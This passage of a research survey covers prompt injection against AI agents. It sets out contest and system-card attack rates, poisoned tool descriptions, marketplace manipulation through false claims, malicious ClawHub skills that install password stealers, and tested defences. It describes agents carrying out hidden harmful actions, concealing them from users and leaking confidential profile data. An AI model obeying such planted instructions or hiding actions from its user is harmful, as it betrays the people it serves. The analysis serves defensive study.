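After the contest, the organisers selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models. One attempt broke 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and ten attempts broke nearly all of them for most models. These results combine direct and indirect attacks. Because the replayed attacks had already succeeded in the contest, the results show how well attacks carry over between models, and a new attack would do worse.

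Extra reasoning slightly improved Claude 3.7 Sonnet's resistance and had a negligible effect on o3-mini. In MCPTox, by contrast, it made the Qwen3 models far more likely to follow poisoned tool descriptions.

### A contest for indirect injection alone

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports a later contest on the same platform that left out direct attacks. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Each participant controlled one fixed part of something the agent would read, such as a tool's response, a file or a web page. In the scenarios for computer-use agents, which work from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard, the injected text appeared in sidebars, advertisements and similar places on simulated websites.

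In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it.

Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They averaged 4.82% for agents calling tools, 3.13% for computer use and 2.51% for coding. Two models were instead more vulnerable in computer use than when calling tools: Gemini 2.5 Pro (16.2% versus 8.9%) and Opus 4.5 (1.1% versus 0.6%). An average over all three kinds of work can therefore understate the risk for a browsing agent that works from screenshots.

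The organisers suggest that coding was safest because its scenarios used authentic transcripts, which may resemble the models' safety training. This ranking doesn't hold in general, since Chen and colleagues found that indirect attacks on Claude Code succeeded most often in coding.

The requirement to hide the attack lowers these rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply passed the second check in about 53% of those cases, which gives the 8.5%. Opus 4.5's replies passed 23.7% of the time, so the same arithmetic implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. AgentDojo would have counted all of these actions as successes, and an attacker who wants a bank transfer may not care whether the user finds out afterwards.

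The organisers describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single-turn attack, which is too strong. Participants did have unusual advantages, since they could read the whole conversation before writing the payload and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. But the rates average all participants' attempts, including those of beginners, and count every failed draft, so a skilled attacker with the same information would do better. The organisers' warning against reading the rates as measures of security in real deployments is better justified.

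### Which attacks carry over

The organisers took 2,679 successful attacks from the second contest and reran them on the 13 models and two others.

| Model | ASR in the contest (%) | ASR when rerunning successful attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Kimi K2, with thinking | 4.8 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5 | 45 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not in the contest | 16 |

The reruns included the model each attack originally targeted, which raises the figures somewhat, although an attack that worked on a model once doesn't always work on it again.

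Attacks that beat strong models often worked on weaker ones, but attacks that beat weak models rarely worked on stronger ones. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The organisers infer that the attacks on strong models exploit a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions. Another possible explanation is that only a very good attack beats Opus 4.5, and a very good attack will work on most models. The data can't show which explanation is right, because there are only 44 attacks, perhaps from a handful of people.

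Someone who plants instructions in a public web page does not need to know which agent will read them. One family of near-identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

### What Anthropic publishes

Developers also attack their own models before release and report some of the results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's are the most detailed. The table gives rates for three kinds of test, taken from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat's coverage of Opus 4.6, and The Decoder's coverage of Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

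| Model and test | Attempts | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's strong attacks | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7 / 33.6 / 63 |
| Opus 4.6, coding, no safeguards | 200 | 0 |
| Opus 4.6, graphical computer use, no safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8 / 78.6 |
| Opus 4.6, graphical computer use, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1 |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan's indirect-injection benchmark | 15 | 5.5 |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan's indirect-injection benchmark | 15 | 2.0 |

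The safeguards are protections around the model, such as classifiers that look for injections. For Opus 4.6, they cut the attacker's final success rate from 78.6% to 57.1%, so the attacker was still more likely than not to succeed eventually. These rates match 11/14 and 8/14, which suggests that the test had 14 scenarios. If so, the attacker succeeded in three fewer scenarios with the safeguards on.

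For a browsing agent, the difference between coding and computer use matters more than the difference between models. A buyer who saw only the coding result would have concluded that Opus 4.6 was immune to prompt injection.

VentureBeat reports that an attacker that adapted to the model's responses hijacked Opus 4.8 in 31.5% of attempts across 129 browser environments, before safeguards engaged. The Decoder reports a rate of zero for the next model, Opus 5, across 129 browser scenarios. The two figures show an improvement in the model only if Anthropic measured both without safeguards. Anthropic does list browser use among the areas where Opus 5's resistance to injection improved most.

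Zero successes in 129 scenarios is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, and that figure assumes the scenarios are a fair sample of what attackers will try. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures in the company's alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. It did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a separate Gray Swan benchmark, and most of its remaining vulnerability was in graphical computer use.

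### Web text in the user's own message

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test reported. It also says that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow one type of malicious instruction. According to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), this type appears in text that users paste in themselves.

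This is the case of the innocent user and the productivity article in OpenAI's Model Spec. The payload comes from the web, but the user pastes it into the one part of the context that the model is supposed to obey. Someone who copies a page into the chat because they distrust browsing agents may therefore be more exposed to the attack. Training a model to ignore instructions in tool outputs does not necessarily teach it to ignore the same words in a user's message, where most instructions are genuine.

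### What OpenAI and Google publish

OpenAI has released several sets of figures for GPT-5.6, which comes in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna. TechRepublic reports the direct and indirect rates that OpenAI added to the system card in August 2026. NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products, quotes the card's robustness scores, where 1 is perfect. The last two columns below show failure rates, calculated by subtracting those scores from 1.

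| Version | Indirect attacks, August tests (%) | Known attacks through connectors (%) | Search and function calling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | 3.77 | 0.0 | 9.0 |
| Terra | 3.32 | 0.0 | 5.4 |
| Luna | 2.94 | 0.1 | 10.3 |

Connectors link the model to outside services such as a mailbox. From that column alone, the problem would look solved. Luna has the lowest rate in one of the other two columns and the highest in the other, so the safest version differs between them.

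Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks in the August tests, so indirect attacks worked roughly 75 times as often. As in the 2025 contest, the direct attacker is the user, so this gap doesn't isolate the effect of position either. The indirect figures are still a useful check on Guo and colleagues' fixed payload, which GPT-5.6 obeyed in at most 0.6% of cases, because OpenAI's own attacks succeeded several times as often.

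Earlier OpenAI cards gave less detail. VentureBeat notes that the card for GPT-5.5 had a single score of 0.963, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4 with thinking, which means the failure rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. VentureBeat rightly objects to comparing this with Anthropic's 31.5%, because OpenAI tested known attacks on one surface, while Anthropic used an attacker that adapted during the test.

According to VentureBeat, neither Google's card for Gemini 3 nor Meta's cards gave a success rate for injection attacks. Google has published rates elsewhere. In a Google DeepMind test described by SecurityWeek, an adaptive attack on an email assistant succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5. Both models are now old, and the test concerned email, so the results are weak evidence of how a current Gemini model handles a web page.

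### No separate figure for tool descriptions

None of these breakdowns separates attacks through tool descriptions from attacks through tool outputs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 groups its injection results under external red teaming, coding, computer use and browser use. OpenAI's categories are connectors, and search and function calling. Both companies sort by the kind of work the agent does, so readers can't tell from a heading like "coding" whether the tests included poisoned MCP descriptions.

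In Arman and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.4 resisted payloads in tool outputs but not in tool descriptions. A developer could therefore report a rate for "function calling" that was accurate for outputs but badly wrong for a customer who connects outside servers. Publishing both rates side by side would take a company little effort if it already runs both tests.

### How a low rate grows over repeated attempts

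If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$P_k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

Opus 4.5's rate of 4.7% per attempt is a good test of this formula because Gray Swan also measured the rate after 10 and 100 attempts. The table's third column comes from a hypothetical case with the same average, in which half of the scenarios can't be broken and the other half break on 9.4% of attempts.

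| Attempts | Formula (%) | Half the scenarios unbreakable (%) | Measured (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 38.2 | 31.4 | 33.6 |
| 100 | 99.2 | 50.0 | 63 |

The formula is nearly right at ten attempts and far too pessimistic at 100. Scenarios differ in difficulty, so the attacker breaks the easy ones early and the remaining attempts are on hard ones. A failed attempt is evidence that the scenario is hard, so attempts aren't independent when we average over scenarios. The invented case, with only two levels of difficulty, comes much closer to the measurements.

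Opus 4.6 shows the same pattern in computer use. With a 17.8% success rate per attempt, the formula gives the attacker a 99% chance of succeeding within 24 attempts, but the measured success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%.

Independence can fail in other ways. If a model nearly always gives the same answer to identical text, resending that text adds almost nothing to the chance of success. An attacker who learns from each failure does better than the formula predicts, because $p$ rises over the attempts. A service that blocks an account after several suspicious requests may never allow the hundredth attempt.

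For a payload on a public web page, the relevant number is usually the expected total of victims, because the attacker gets one attempt at each of many visitors. If 100,000 agents read the page and 0.5% obey, the attacker can expect 500 victims. An attack can therefore be worthwhile even if its success rate looks negligible for one user. The calculation holds even if the attempts aren't independent, since the expected total is the number of attempts multiplied by the average success rate.

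### Attempts, demonstrations and harm

To estimate how many people web injections actually hurt, we would need three quantities:

$$\text{expected harm} = \text{pages read} \times \text{share with a payload} \times \text{ASR}$$

Contests and system cards measure only how often an agent obeys a payload it reads. They put a payload in front of the agent every time, whereas most web pages contain none. If, hypothetically, one page in a million had a working payload and an agent obeyed 5% of the payloads it read, it would have to read 20 million pages, on average, before obeying one. The rarity of payloads would not protect against a targeted attack, where someone sends the victim to a prepared page.

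Some reports from outside the laboratory count planted text, while others count successful tests or victims, so they are evidence of different things. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei reported that 17 academic preprints contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers to give a favourable verdict. These were real attempts by people who hoped to benefit, but the count doesn't show that any reviewer's software followed the instructions.

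A month later, Brave, which makes a web browser, demonstrated an attack on Comet, a competing browser with a built-in agent. Its researchers put instructions in a Reddit comment and asked Comet to summarise the page. The agent looked up the user's email address, read a one-time login code in the user's mail and posted both where the attacker could see them. The attack used the agent's access to logged-in accounts, which is what makes such a browser dangerous, but the account belonged to the researchers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* cites a series of similar demonstrations against products in use. These demonstrations prove that the weakness exists outside benchmarks, but they don't measure how often criminals exploit it.

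Thefts of this kind would also be hard to count, because a victim who sees a normal summary has no reason to report anything. The second contest rewarded attacks that left no trace in the agent's reply, and participants managed this thousands of times.

OpenAI, for its part, conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

### Websites that supply tools

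Today, a site's text reaches the agent as tool output, which the Model Spec gives no authority. WebMCP, a proposed browser standard, would let a site supply tool descriptions as well. A hotel could offer a booking tool, and the agent would call it instead of working out which buttons to press. This should make browsing agents faster and more reliable, but it would also let strangers write tool descriptions, and some models are much easier to attack through those.

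GPT-5.4 is one such model, and *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* found that attacks through the descriptions of website tools still often succeeded against it.

WebMCP also makes it harder for users to check tool descriptions. With ordinary MCP, a user installs a server once and can, at least in theory, read its descriptions then. With WebMCP, a website can offer its tools when the agent opens the page, so an agent comparing twenty hotels might load descriptions from twenty companies in a few minutes. Asking the user to approve each one would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

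Registering a tool normally requires control over the page's code, so an attacker has to own the site, break into it or supply code that it runs, as some advertisers do. A hotel guest who writes a review can plant text but can't add a tool. The browser can also identify which site each description came from, so it could stop a hotel's tools from influencing what the agent does in the user's mail. The browser or the harness has to provide that protection, because the model receives the hotel's and the mail tool's descriptions as text in the same context.

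## Marketplace data: listings, tool catalogues and skill registries

Most text in a marketplace, such as a hotel's web page or the description of its booking tool, is written to win customers, and its author profits if an agent picks that listing over another. An agent has to compare listings to choose one, so it can't disregard them as it could a stray command in an email. Researchers have studied how sellers exploit this in simulated shops, tool catalogues and skill registries.

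### Instructions, false claims and promotion

A hotel that wants more bookings from agents could put an instruction in its listing, telling agents to book it and ignore its rivals. It could make a false claim, such as having a safety certificate it never received. Or it could use ordinary promotion, such as praising its breakfast and view.

Only an instruction in the listing is prompt injection. A false claim contains no instruction, and the agent treats it as evidence. If the agent believes the claim, it books the hotel while still doing what its user asked. The agent also treats promotion as evidence, but promotion is either true or too vague to be false.

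*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), a simulation of competing merchants, defines false claims precisely. Each product has a fixed set of true attributes, of which the merchant sees only some. Advertising an attribute outside the full set counts as fabrication, but correctly guessing an unseen attribute does not. A merchant who adds four attributes, one of them untrue, has a fabrication level of 0.25. Applying this definition requires a complete list of each product's true attributes, which a real marketplace usually lacks.

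### Microsoft's simulated market

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a market built at Microsoft in which agents both buy and sell. A customer's agent might look for two particular dishes from a restaurant with live music. It searches for businesses, exchanges messages with their agents, receives priced proposals and pays for one. The researchers generated all the data, for Mexican restaurants in one version and contractors in another, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses.

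They scored each purchase by the customer's utility:

$$U = V \times F - P$$

Here $P$ is the price, $V$ is what a fulfilled request is worth to the customer, and $F$ is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The researchers set $V$ at twice the average price of the requested items. If the dishes usually cost $20, a customer who pays $18 gains $22 if the order meets every requirement, but loses $18 if, for example, the restaurant lacks the live music they asked for.

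To test manipulation, the researchers rewrote the descriptions of some businesses and compared them with an honest version. They tried five kinds of text:

- false credentials, such as awards and certifications
- social proof, such as invented reviews and customer numbers
- frightening claims about competitors
- a planted instruction to choose the business
- a stronger planted instruction, framed as an emergency and accompanied by false allegations about rivals

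The researchers then counted how many payments, out of a possible three, the manipulative businesses received. Sonnet 4.5 hardly reacted to any of the five. Agents running GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash typically averaged fewer than one such payment. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash under the stronger instruction in the restaurant market, which averaged 1.6. The paper describes this as a drop, but it looks like a rise, since the usual average was below 1.0.

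GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B did much worse. Planted instructions often diverted all of their payments to the manipulative business. False credentials and social proof also led GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B to pay that business more, so a seller could profit from these two models without planting any instructions. Qwen3-14B sent manipulators very little, but only because it seldom managed to pay anyone.

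The results don't cleanly separate the effect of instructions from that of false claims, because the stronger instruction contained both. Its extra effect may have come from its allegations about rivals. The models are also old by now, and even Sonnet 4.5 dates from 2025.

Reply speed mattered more than dishonesty for the strongest models. Every model favoured the first proposal it received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times. In the contractor market, however, GPT-4.1 accepted 60% of first proposals and 13.3% of third ones, a ratio of 4.5. A business can therefore win most of the payments for reasons unrelated to its description, so comparison with an honest listing is essential.

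### Invented facts in a negotiation

In May 2026, several of the same researchers returned to the question in *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026), which reduced the market to one buyer and one seller of coffee beans. The seller values each bean at $4 and the buyer values it at $8, so both gain from any price in between. In 1,000 negotiations without special tactics, GPT-5 agents always agreed on a price in that range.

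The researchers then gave the buyer a large pool of strange tactics, many of which relied on invented facts, such as a treaty that capped the price of beans or a technical limit in the buyer's payment system. The seller sometimes accepted less than $4 a bean, which was worse for it than making no sale. The main experiments used GPT-5.1, and the researchers say forthcoming work shows a similar weakness in GPT-5.4.

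They contrast this with the earlier market, where Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to planted instructions. The contrast is a fair warning about the range of attacks researchers had tried, but the model differed as well as the attack. The buyer here also tells lies during a live conversation, whereas a seller's listing has to work on every agent that reads it.

### Which of two identical tools does an agent pick?

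An agent choosing from a tool catalogue may have little information about each tool beyond its provider's description. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much the wording affects which tool a model uses. They offered models two tools that did the same thing and edited the description of one. They ran 258 requests with the tools in both orders, because order alone had a large effect. When the descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 used the first tool correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%.

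The table shows how often each model correctly used the edited tool and the original one. A model could call both, so the rates may not add up to 100%.

| What the added text does | GPT-4.1: edited / original (%) | Qwen2.5-7B: edited / original (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks agents to use the tool | 71.5 / 23.6 | 49.8 / 25.4 |
| Praises the tool | 79.5 / 18.0 | 58.1 / 18.2 |
| Praises it and asks agents to use it | 78.3 / 10.5 | 66.9 / 8.5 |
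| States that developers actively maintain it | 79.7 / 18.6 | 47.7 / 27.1 |
| Names OpenAI as its developer | 62.4 / 43.2 | 37.8 / 37.4 |
| Claims 100,000 users | 57.9 / 45.0 | 38.2 / 37.8 |

Praise alone worked better than a request alone on both models. Even if a filter removed every request from the catalogue, GPT-4.1 would still use the praised tool more than four times as often as an otherwise identical tool. The claim about maintenance worked almost as well on GPT-4.1, and unlike the praise, it is a factual claim that could be false.

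When Faghih and colleagues combined several edits, both models used the edited tool more than 11 times as often as the original. The combination didn't generalise well. Across ten models, it beat the original description by 56.3% to 18.3%, while assertive wording alone won by 81.8% to 7.3%. All ten date from 2025 or earlier, and most are small.

Nobody was harmed in these tests. The two tools were identical, and GPT-4.1 handled about 80% of the requests correctly whichever description it preferred.

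### Malicious tools designed to be chosen

An attacker can use the same preference to promote a harmful tool. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested an automated attack called ToolHijacker on catalogues too large for a model to read in full. A search program first retrieves a few descriptions that resemble the user's request, five by default, and the model then selects one of those tools. To succeed, a malicious description must be both retrieved and selected.

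The often-quoted 96.43% success rate is for GPT-4o choosing tools from MetaTool, one of two test catalogues, under one version of the attack. When GPT-4o chose from the other catalogue, ToolBench, which has 9,650 legitimate tools, the same version succeeded 85.14% of the time. Both figures are averages over seven tasks, and the researchers phrased each task in 100 ways. Across all eight models tested, this version's success rates ran from 83.4% to 99.7% with MetaTool and from 77.6% to 93.3% with ToolBench. The models, which include GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 2, all date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

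On one task, GPT-4o chose the attacker's tool in 99% of cases when the tool had its full malicious description, but in just 5% when the description covered only the tool's function. The function-only description still reached the model every time, so relevance alone does not explain why the model chose the tool.

Simple planted commands did much worse, succeeding at most 32.1% of the time against GPT-4o. Shi and colleagues explain that the search program seldom retrieves them because a bare command doesn't resemble a user's request. So catalogue search gives some accidental protection against crude injection, but it doesn't protect against a description that also fits the task.

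*Attractive Metadata Attack* (Mo, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that makes a malicious tool's name, description and parameter list unusually appealing while keeping them valid, without planting any commands. It succeeded 81% to 95% of the time across ten simulated settings, such as IT operations and investment, so the "81%" in some summaries is the bottom of a range. The four models tested, all now old, were Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o-mini.

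The researchers gave each agent an invented user profile with 11 personal details, which the system prompt marked as confidential. They report significant leaks of this information through the malicious tools, with almost no effect on the user's task. The conference abstract of *Attractive Metadata Attack* adds that the attack still worked against defences in the prompt and against auditors that look for suspicious behaviour.

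### Exaggeration without an attacker

Sellers may fill a catalogue with false claims even without an attacker. Earlier market simulations gave them an obvious way to lie. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), for example, a seller chooses the quality it advertises separately from the quality it produces. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) instead gave seller agents real tools and a single aim, to be selected more often. The prompt did not mention honesty or exaggeration.

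The experiment used ten tools that fetch data from Amazon and ten that fetch data from Instagram. Running every tool on 30 products or accounts first showed which tools could answer each of 360 questions per platform, such as how many followers an account has. The sellers then rewrote their tools' descriptions before each of 19 rounds. The buyers, Claude Code with Opus 5 and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, saw only the descriptions, in random order.

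Tool descriptions promised more over time with all five seller models. With four of the models, the exaggeration was mild and buyers kept choosing tools that could do the job. Sellers running Gemini 3.8 Flash ended with an average of 4.7 claims per Amazon description that their own sample data contradicted, compared with at most 0.8 for the other models. The Gemini sellers also copied their most popular competitors until the descriptions looked alike.

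The buyers then had no way to tell the tools apart, and took the first one in the list for 61% to 79% of the questions:

| Questions answered | Providers' original descriptions (%) | After rewriting by Gemini sellers (%) | Random choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 88–89 | 29–31 | 28 |
| Instagram | 74–80 | 40 | 35 |

Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 almost never obeyed planted instructions in Guo and colleagues' tests of files, messages and reviews. That resistance did not protect them as buyers in Tang and colleagues' test, because the sellers planted no instructions. Even a perfectly sceptical buyer could have done little better than guess, because Tang and colleagues had withheld vendors' names, usage counts and every other clue.

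Adding a sentence to the sellers' instructions asking them to claim only what their tools returned reduced the Gemini sellers' exaggeration to a mild level. In a real market, the vendor writes those instructions and may prefer to leave that sentence out.

### What an instruction detector misses

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, tested a single false claim that the agent had evidence against. The user asks for a software package that its developers still maintain. The agent sees two candidates, and one publisher's description falsely states that work on the rival has stopped, or casts similar doubt on it. The catalogue's own data can favour the rival, for example by showing a more recent release and far more downloads.

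The false claim won 50.7% of 840 decisions across 13 models:

| Model | Decisions won by the false claim | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0 of 24 | 0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 3 of 72 | 4.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24 of 72 | 33.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 24 | 41.7 |
| Phi-4 | 59 of 72 | 81.9 |
| Mistral Nemo | 63 of 72 | 87.5 |

When agents had to call an installation tool rather than name a package, Opus 5 passed it the package promoted with a false statement in 43 of 72 cases (59.7%), and GPT-5.5 never did. The task differs too much from Guo and colleagues' tests for an exact comparison. Still, a model can be good at ignoring planted instructions and act on a false statement, although GPT-5.5's results show that this isn't inevitable.

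A defence that looks for instructions has nothing to find in such a description. Louck and colleagues read 12 published defences and sorted them by the question each one asks about a text:

- Did it come through a legitimate channel? Yes, since the publisher posted it under its own name.
- Did it change the agent's decision? Yes, but honest descriptions are also supposed to do that.
- Does the resulting action serve the user's request? Apparently, because the user asked for a package and the agent installs one.

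Each answer is correct, but the false claim still gets through. One defence scores each sentence by how much it reads like a command and keeps low-scoring sentences word for word, so by design it would keep a plain false statement.

Ordinary promotion also contains no instruction, and a detector is right to let it pass, because without descriptions an agent would have little basis for choosing. But a true advertisement and a false one can have the same form, so a platform would need to know the facts to tell them apart. Package registries don't record some of those facts, such as whether a rival's developers have privately decided to abandon their project.

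Louck and colleagues propose checking who is entitled to make a claim instead of whether it is true. A publisher could describe its own package but not declare a competitor's package dead. They acknowledge that this rule would not catch ToolHijacker, because the attacker in that case praises their own tool. The Gemini sellers' inflated descriptions would pass for the same reason.

The effect of a false claim also depends on what the agent can check. When the task was to choose a product by its displayed star rating, claims that disputed the rating's meaning changed 4 of 59 decisions (6.8%). In a different set of shopping scenarios, the seller falsely said that a rival product had been discontinued, and the listing had no field the agent could check this against. The same model changed its choice in 39 of 75 of those decisions (52%). The paper credits those scenarios to another group, but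 its reference list gives the same three authors, so they aren't independent confirmation.

### Being chosen and leaking data

Papers on tool selection and papers on data theft both report an "attack success rate", but the two rates count very different events. An agent that picks an attacker's tool has made a choice that its user asked it to make. Any harm depends on what the tool does next:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{chosen}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{chosen})$$

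Attack success rates for selection estimate only the chance that an agent picks a tool, not the harm that follows. In Faghih and colleagues' tests, that harm was zero because the tools were identical. ToolHijacker's 96.43% is the share of trials in which GPT-4o named the malicious tool, which never ran. An injection that makes an agent email private files to a stranger in 5% of runs would be far more serious than a tool that is selected 96% of the time and then works as it should.

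Leak rates and selection rates also have different baselines. An agent that sees no payload almost never sends its user's files to an attacker, so nearly all of a leak rate is due to the attack. But an agent choosing between tools has to pick one, so a tool can have a high selection rate without any attack. GPT-4.1, for example, used the first of two identical tools 80.2% of the time. A selection rate therefore means little without the rate for an honest description, such as the 5% that ToolHijacker's tool achieved on one task when its description plainly stated its function.

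Two benchmarks can score the same event in opposite ways. If an agent reads a poisoned description and calls the attacker's tool, MCPTox counts the attack as a failure, but Mo and colleagues count it as having achieved its first aim.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

Criminals have already distributed malicious skills on a large scale through ClawHub, the public skill registry for OpenClaw, the personal assistant that Chen and colleagues tested. In late January 2026, they began uploading skills that posed as cryptocurrency tools and social media managers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malicious OpenClaw ‘skill’ targets crypto users on ClawHub* and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026).

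Several teams then counted them. Underhill (2026), in *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub*, reports Koi Security's audit of the whole registry. *ClawdPwned*, a conference paper, describes another. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, followed the registry from February to May and also cites an early estimate by Bitdefender.

| Who counted | What they examined | Malicious skills | Reported by |
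|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSourceMalware | Uploads of 27–29 January | At least 14 | Tom's Hardware |
| Security researchers | ClawHub and GitHub, 27 January to 1 February | More than 230 | ThaiCERT |
| Koi Security | All 2,857 skills on ClawHub | 341 (11.9%) | Underhill |
| Bitdefender | Skills from the first few weeks | About 17% | Unit 42 |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 public skills | 49 "likely malicious" (1.9%) | *ClawdPwned* |

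The shares range from 1.9% to 17%, and no single figure describes the registry. The teams examined different sets of skills and may have defined "malicious" differently, and malicious skills appeared and disappeared quickly. Koi attributed 335 of its 341 cases to what looked like one campaign, so its 11.9% mostly reflects one group's activity. Without that campaign, it would have found six malicious skills in about 2,500.

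Unlike the WhatsApp demonstration, these were real attacks, and they involved planted instructions. Typically, a skill's documentation included instructions to complete a setup step before using the skill, and that step installed password-stealing software. Some victims may have followed the instructions themselves, and in other cases the agent may have followed them. The counts cover uploads, not infected computers, so they don't show how often either happened.

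ClawHub responded by scanning skills with VirusTotal, a service that checks files against many malware detectors, and with a code-analysis tool called ClawScan. It blocks downloads of skills that the scans flag as malicious. Unit 42 still found five harmful skills available. Two installed password-stealing software on Macs, and a third hid its malware in a file too large for many scanners to process. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them.

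The other two contained no conventional malware. One had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet so that the operator could profit from the launch of a new token. The second offered to compare banks, brokers and exchanges, and told the agent to always use the publisher's referral links. The publisher could change the list of recommended products after installation.

The referral skill combined an instruction with something close to ordinary promotion. Many legitimate comparison sites earn money from referrals, and the products it recommended may have been genuine. But the user thought the advice came from their own assistant and had no reason to suspect that someone was earning money from it.

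Searching for instructions doesn't identify malicious skills either, because a skill consists almost entirely of commands. A command to the agent is suspicious in a hotel listing because it is out of place, but a scanner for skills has to assess what each command would do and whether the user would want it.

In June 2026, ClawHub announced a partnership with NVIDIA, which will run its own analysis tool on every skill and help document what each one does. The documentation could expose a skill like the financial adviser, but only if it includes who profits from the skill's links.

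## Defences tested on more than one surface

ClawHub scans a skill before any agent loads it. Other defences change what the agent reads or check what it is about to do, and most of them protect some surfaces better than others. Arman and colleagues tested three defences on three models in AgentDojo's banking suite, placing the same payload in either a tool's output or its description.

| Defence | Output ASR (%) | Description ASR (%) | Ordinary tasks completed (%) |
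|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1 | 51.1 | 64.6 |
| Repeating the user's request | 10.4 | 54.6 | 72.9 |
| Marking untrusted text | 17.4 | 53.9 | 68.8 |
| Filtering the tools | 0.0 | 0.0 | 27.1 |

In the first defence, the harness repeats the user's original request after each tool result. The user's request is then the newest text in the context, which weakens a payload at the end of a tool's output. The defence does little against a poisoned tool description, which doesn't depend on being recent.

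Marking untrusted text, also called spotlighting, means putting markers around each tool output and telling the model to treat everything between them as data. Descriptions sit outside the markers, which is probably why they stayed as dangerous as before. Marking also did surprisingly little for outputs, lowering the rate by only 0.7 points, although Arman and colleagues write that both of these defences substantially reduced attacks through outputs. The published output rates are consistent with 144 attempts, which would mean marking stopped one attack. When the request was repeated, the description rate rose from 51.1% to 54.6%, which would be about five attacks, too few to show that repeating the request does harm.

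Before the agent starts work, the filter withholds tools the task doesn't seem to need. In this experiment both payloads came from the attacker's own tool, so withholding that tool removed both the poisoned description and the poisoned output. A payload in an email that the user has asked the agent to read would arrive through a tool the filter has to keep, so the 0% for outputs may not hold against outsiders who can only write data. The filter also withheld tools that the user's task needed, and the agents completed about 13 of 48 ordinary tasks instead of 31.

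### The same defences against text in the user's turn

Ying and colleagues tested some of the same defence ideas against payloads in the user's turn and in tool outputs. The columns below show how much each defence helped on each surface. They don't show which surface is more dangerous, because the two benchmarks use different tasks. All attack rates are for the payload style that worked best in tool outputs.

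| Defence | User's turn ASR (%) | Tool output ASR (%) | Ordinary tasks completed: user's turn / tool output tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0 | 45.1 | 94.3 / 85.0 |
| Repeating the user's request | 93.2 | 17.6 | 100.0 / 90.0 |
| Marking untrusted text | 6.1 | 0.3 | 87.4 / 62.5 |
| Detector that stops the task | 86.4 | 3.6 | 91.3 / 40.0 |

Repeating the request helped with outputs again but did almost nothing on the other surface. Marking nearly eliminated the attacks in this test, although it had made no difference in Arman and colleagues' test. The two teams used different payloads, and perhaps different ways of marking, so neither result can safely be assumed to hold in another set-up.

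The detector, a small model trained to recognise injections, caught most payloads in tool outputs but missed most of those in the user's turn. It also blocked so much legitimate work that the agent completed fewer than half as many ordinary AgentDojo tasks. On the text-processing tasks, it appeared to do no such harm but gave little protection, so testing on either set of tasks alone would have given a misleading picture of both its protection and its effect on legitimate work.

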